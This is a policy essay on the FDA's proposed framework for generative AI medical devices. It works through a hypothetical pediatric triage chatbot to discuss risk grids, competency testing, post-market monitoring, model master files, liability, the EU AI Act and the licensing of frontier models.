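The FDA suggests placing each function of a product on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The most detailed public account is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), which gives four levels of independence:

- information that doesn't point to an action, such as a score for heart disease risk
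- information that directs an action, such as advice to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

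Suppose a children's clinic offers parents a chat app for use at night. A parent describes their child's symptoms, and the app advises staying at home, calling the clinic in the morning or going to the emergency department. The app's maker pays an AI company to use its language model.

The app tells parents what to do, and a mistake can have severe consequences because meningitis can look like flu at first. The FDA may also rank its risk higher because parents can't check the advice. The maker couldn't lower the ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to each answer, since the agency would judge how directive the advice actually is. The FDA would also consider how conversations realistically develop, since a parent might start by asking how to use a thermometer and then mention that the baby is hard to wake.

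The FDA would count unnecessary emergency visits as harm too. Suppose parents have 10,000 conversations a month with the app, and 100 of the children are seriously ill. If the app sends 95 of those 100 to hospital, along with 10% of the others, 990 of its 1,085 referrals are unnecessary.

Covington points out that the FDA hasn't explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants clearer criteria, but its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the grid should guide how much evidence a maker provides, not which regulatory route its product takes. The Chamber warns that sharp category lines would lead companies to design products around the categories rather than the risk. This is a fair concern, given how much regulation a US carmaker avoids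 by calling its system driver assistance. But the Chamber's members include makers of devices and foundation models, who would benefit if the grid couldn't be used to put a product on a stricter route.

### Examining a device like a clinician

The FDA reasons that it can't test every conversation with a chatbot, just as medical schools don't test students on every patient they might meet. It is considering a competency assessment modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The maker would first test the finished product, not the foundation model alone, on up to ten groups of abilities, depending on the product. The right-hand column gives examples of these abilities for the parents' app.

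| Ability | What a test of the parents' app might check |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising emergencies | Does it react if a parent mentions in passing that the baby is hard to wake? |
| Staying within scope | Does it avoid treating the parent's own illness, without refusing ordinary questions about the child? |
| Admitting uncertainty | Does it tell the parent when a description isn't enough to judge a rash? |
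| Medical knowledge | Does it follow current advice on fever for the child's age? |
| Gathering information | Does it ask whether the child is drinking? |
| Calculation | Does it notice that the parent gave a weight in pounds, not kilograms? |
| Communication | Does a tired parent understand what to do? |
| Consistency | Does it give the same advice if the parent words the question differently? |
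| Performance across groups | Is it as accurate for parents who speak little English? |
| Acting through other software | If it books an appointment, does it notice that the booking failed? |

The maker might then have to confirm the results with one or more of five kinds of clinical evidence. From least to most demanding, these are past patients' data, a "shadow" trial in which the software runs without affecting care, conversations with actors, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study.

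Transcripts from the clinic's old telephone line contain parents' answers to a nurse's questions, so they can't show whether the parents' app would have asked better or worse ones. A shadow trial on live calls has the same problem, and it would also include few emergencies. If 20 of 2,000 callers had a seriously ill child and the app recognised all 20, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would still be about 14%. Actors can answer whatever the app asks, and they can play many emergencies. If they played 300 and the app recognised them all, the upper bound would be about 1%, although only for cases like the ones the researchers wrote. Actors also tend to describe symptoms more clearly than frightened parents do. A sensible plan would therefore use actors for the emergencies and real parents to check that people understand and follow the advice.

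Where no single answer is correct, the FDA might compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. An app slightly worse than the median nurse could still be an improvement for parents who would otherwise have nobody to ask at night. Comparing the app with a panel would show how good its advice is, but not whether parents are better off with it.

The comparison with licensing has a weakness. An exam works for doctors partly because their abilities tend to go together. Someone who can treat meningitis can almost certainly tell pounds from kilograms. A language model may answer the meningitis questions well and still confuse the units, so passing ten groups of tests is weaker evidence of how it will handle untested cases. The FDA also acknowledges that a public test's questions may have been in a model's training data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word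 "competency" because it implies a general ability, and asks for tests of specific tasks instead. That seems right, though the FDA could easily turn most of its ten groups into lists of tasks.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises a more basic problem. Makers are supposed to derive their pass marks from written requirements, but the FDA does not explain how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Aviation engineers have the same problem with neural networks, and the exam format does not solve it.

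The FDA would also consider letting a language model mark the tests, if that model is qualified and independent of both the device maker and the developer of the model underlying the device. Innolitics favours this because clinicians could mark 1,000 reports and a model could mark the next 9,000. But a marking model trained on much the same text as the device may make the same mistakes, so clinicians would need to check a random sample of its decisions throughout, including answers it marked as correct.

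### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The paper's most important idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the product closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. The TEMPO pilot is already testing a version of this approach.

Since 2024, Innolitics has campaigned for regulators to accept less premarket evidence in exchange for more monitoring after release. It argues that a premarket study tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The firm earns money by helping manufacturers get authorization, but its argument is a good one when products change often. Lenz is more doubtful. The FDA has suggested similar trades in earlier guidance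 but has been reluctant to make them, and she thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

Makers may also want lighter premarket testing without accepting more monitoring in return. In an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed opposed prescriptive new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. A regulator that relaxes premarket testing before it settles the monitoring requirements could end up without strict testing or monitoring.

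Whether monitoring can replace a trial depends on what it measures. Suppose the parents' app misses 14 of the 100 seriously ill children each month, when the maker expected it to miss five. If clinicians review 200 of the 10,000 conversations at random, they will see about two seriously ill children a month and could take years to notice the extra misses. If the clinic checks which children went to hospital within two days of a conversation, it could find most of the 14 in the first month, and so many would be unlikely to occur by chance. The FDA should therefore ask a maker for its source of outcome data before agreeing to accept monitoring in place of a trial. Many makers won't have one, because patients go to hospitals that have no connection with the maker.

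The value of the trade also depends on what people would do without the product. If parents would have kept 20 of those 100 children at home, even the version that misses 14 helps, and delaying it a year for a trial would do some harm. If the app replaces a nurse who would have missed three, selling it early does harm until someone withdraws it.

### A confidential file on the underlying model

The maker of the parents' app may know little about the model it rents. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the model can affect when the app refuses to answer, how it words its advice and which version is running. The FDA asks whether model developers might voluntarily send it a confidential "master file". With the developer's permission, app makers could refer to the file in their own FDA applications without seeing its contents.

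A lawyer told MedTech Dive that the FDA does something similar for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules can tell the agency what is in them without telling the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

The FDA's list of possible contents includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients, and a commitment to announce updates. The comparison with capsules is limited, because a reviewer can't use a model's architecture to predict how it will answer a parent the way a chemist can use a capsule's ingredients to predict how it will dissolve. The list of known failures and the commitment on updates would probably be the most useful, because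 a reviewer could use them to decide what to test in the app and when to test it again.

A file could also save work, since 50 products may use the same model. But the FDA concedes that developers have limited incentive to disclose anything, and a developer with embarrassing results is the least likely to volunteer them. App makers could strengthen that incentive by preferring models that have a file. However, medical apps are probably a small market for the largest AI companies, so the added incentive may be weak.

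### Who would be responsible

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers want manufacturers to be accountable for the safety and performance of these tools, because manufacturers are best placed to evaluate them. According to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026), a telehealth lobby group agrees that manufacturers should be accountable. It also wants predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) and joint federal and state "sandboxes", which usually means supervised trials under relaxed rules.

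In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted policies to keep AI under physicians' oversight, with transparency and audits (Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026)). This oversight can make it harder to hold makers responsible for errors. If a doctor has to approve each output, the maker can argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake, as carmakers argue about drivers. A clear rule would have to state which errors a doctor can reasonably notice, such as an absurd dose, and which they can't, such as a symptom that the software left out of its summary.

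In the United States, the states license doctors, and the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. Some legal experts are therefore concerned about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Members of an FDA advisory panel had already debated this in 2024, and some asked whether the agency should be involved at all, RAPS reported. The agency's strongest answer is that software intended to diagnose or treat disease is a device under the law, regardless of who used to do that work. That would support the FDA's authority to authorize the parents' app, but it is less clear that the agency could suspend an app for poor results the way a state medical board suspends a doctor.

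### Where general-purpose models break the method

Even the parents' app is an easy case, because its maker chose one purpose for it and can stop it from discussing anything else. The company behind the underlying model has not chosen a single purpose for the model or limited it to one.

In its 2024 paper, the FDA warned that uncertainty about the limits of a generative device's output can make its intended use hard to confirm. Without a clear intended use, the agency struggles to judge the risk and decide which requirements apply. *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024), an opinion article in Harvard Business Review, concludes that approval for very specific clinical purposes won't work for generative AI. US bank regulators avoided the question by leaving generative AI out of their model guidance. Regulators might do better to consider foreseeable use, as NHTSA did when it held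 that Tesla should have expected drivers to misuse Autopilot. If a chatbot company's own records show that many people ask about chest pain, a regulator could require the company to test those answers, regardless of its terms of service. The FDA would probably need new legal powers to do this. A company could also respond by making its chatbot refuse all health questions, which would harm people who now get useful answers.

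The range of inputs is also far too large to cover. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a sick child give more than a million combinations, before counting the different ways a parent might describe them. The maker of a narrow product can reduce the problem with fixed rules. The parents' app, for example, could ask for the baby's age and temperature in a form, and conventional software could send every feverish baby under three months to hospital, whatever the language model suggests. The maker of a general-purpose model can't write such rules for every subject, though it can for a few known dangers.

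Regulators are also used to having one firm responsible for a product. With the parents' app, an AI company trains the model, a second company builds the app, and the clinic may change its instructions. Suppose an update makes the model worse at recognising dehydration, and 50 medical apps use it. Each maker might see one or two strange cases and treat them as bad luck. The FDA could find the pattern only if the reports recorded which model and version each product used. Requiring makers to include both would add little work and would not depend on model developers volunteering information.

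Finally, the device maker may not control when its model changes. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's options for handling changes range from records in the maker's own quality system to authorization before each change. The FDA also asks how makers should detect changes made by a supplier. Innolitics has suggested repeating the same tests every night. This would quickly reveal a large drop in performance. But if an update raised the error rate from 1% to 2%, a test with 200 cases would show about two extra errors, which the maker could easily dismiss.

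### European law covers the model as well as the product

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models directly. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document new models and give technical information to companies that build products on them, with exceptions for many openly released models. A European maker of the parents' app would therefore be legally entitled to some of the information that the FDA hopes developers will volunteer. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

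None of these rules requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, have it restricted or withdrawn. This is closer to how the United States regulates cars than to how Europe does.

The Act treats products already covered by other laws in two ways. A medical device that contains AI and needs a notified body's approval generally counts as high-risk, and its maker must meet the Act's requirements on data, records and human oversight as well as the device rules. Cars and aircraft remain under their existing laws, and the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The high-risk duties for such products were originally due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year, and the next month it proposed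 treating medical devices more like cars and aircraft. Device makers had complained about having to meet two overlapping sets of rules. The drawback of the change is that common requirements for AI would apply to medical devices only once the device rules were rewritten to include them.

### Should the most capable models need a licence?

Some writers want governments to license frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, much as they license drugs or aircraft. An earlier proposal, Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), called for a US agency whose powers would include keeping certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on the FDA's experience in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended that developers bear the burden of proof and need approval at key points, that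 regulators and outside evaluators have continuing access, and that mandatory fees pay for regulation.

The record of other regulators gives some support to requiring permission before release, since companies that needed permission had to pay for the evidence. Errors can also be harder to correct after release in AI than in cars. Waymo could update its whole fleet in 12 days, but a developer that publishes its model's parameters can't recall the copies. If such a model helped people make a dangerous virus, correction after release would come too late.

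In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine approval regulation, which they define as a government licensing a product based at least partly on experiments it requires. They find that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, nobody knows the probability of the worst harms, the harms can spread beyond the user, and many firms contribute to the result. They don't reject approval altogether, and think better testing and experience with other AI rules could solve some of these problems.

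One objection to licensing general-purpose AI is that nobody agrees on what a model would have to achieve. The FDA could require IDx-DR to find 85% of diseased eyes because experts could establish which eyes were diseased, but there is no equivalent score for a general-purpose model. Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence could cover a few named dangers. For example, a regulator could require a trial comparing novices who plan a harmless laboratory task with the model's help to novices who plan it without. This is a good reply for dangers that people can already describe. For other dangers, regulators would be in a similar position to aviation regulators, who still have not agreed on what evidence to require for neural networks in the most critical functions.

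Critics also point out that many of the harms from general-purpose AI fall outside any intended use. A drug's main risks come from taking it, whereas a frontier model's may come from criminals using it, or from the model doing something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. But aircraft certification already starts from possible failures rather than the purpose of the flight. A developer could likewise submit a safety case covering the main ways its model could cause serious harm, as long as outside experts had the right to add dangers the developer left out.

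Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, is a more serious worry. A few companies employ most of the people who understand these models, and an agency would have to learn from them, as EASA learned from Daedalean. Expensive tests would also keep out smaller rivals, so critics were understandably suspicious when OpenAI's chief executive recommended licensing to the US Senate in 2023. Fees can pay for independent staff, as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests, but the FDA's experience suggests that fees mainly protect the work companies want. An agency could reduce the danger by publishing the reasons for its decisions, unlike the RDW, and by exempting models well below the frontier.

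Delay is the other main drawback. Developers release new models every few months, and a year-long review would deny people better medical advice and software, including security tools. A regulator could limit this by reviewing only models that are clearly more capable than those it has already approved, and by allowing a limited release during review. Those rules would work only if the regulator could measure capability reliably and developers didn't split a large advance into several small ones.

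A licence to sell would also come too late to address some of the dangers. A developer can use a powerful model inside the company for months before selling it, and thieves could steal the model during that time. Aviation regulators already deal with a similar problem by requiring permission for a new type of aircraft's test flights, long before it carries paying passengers.
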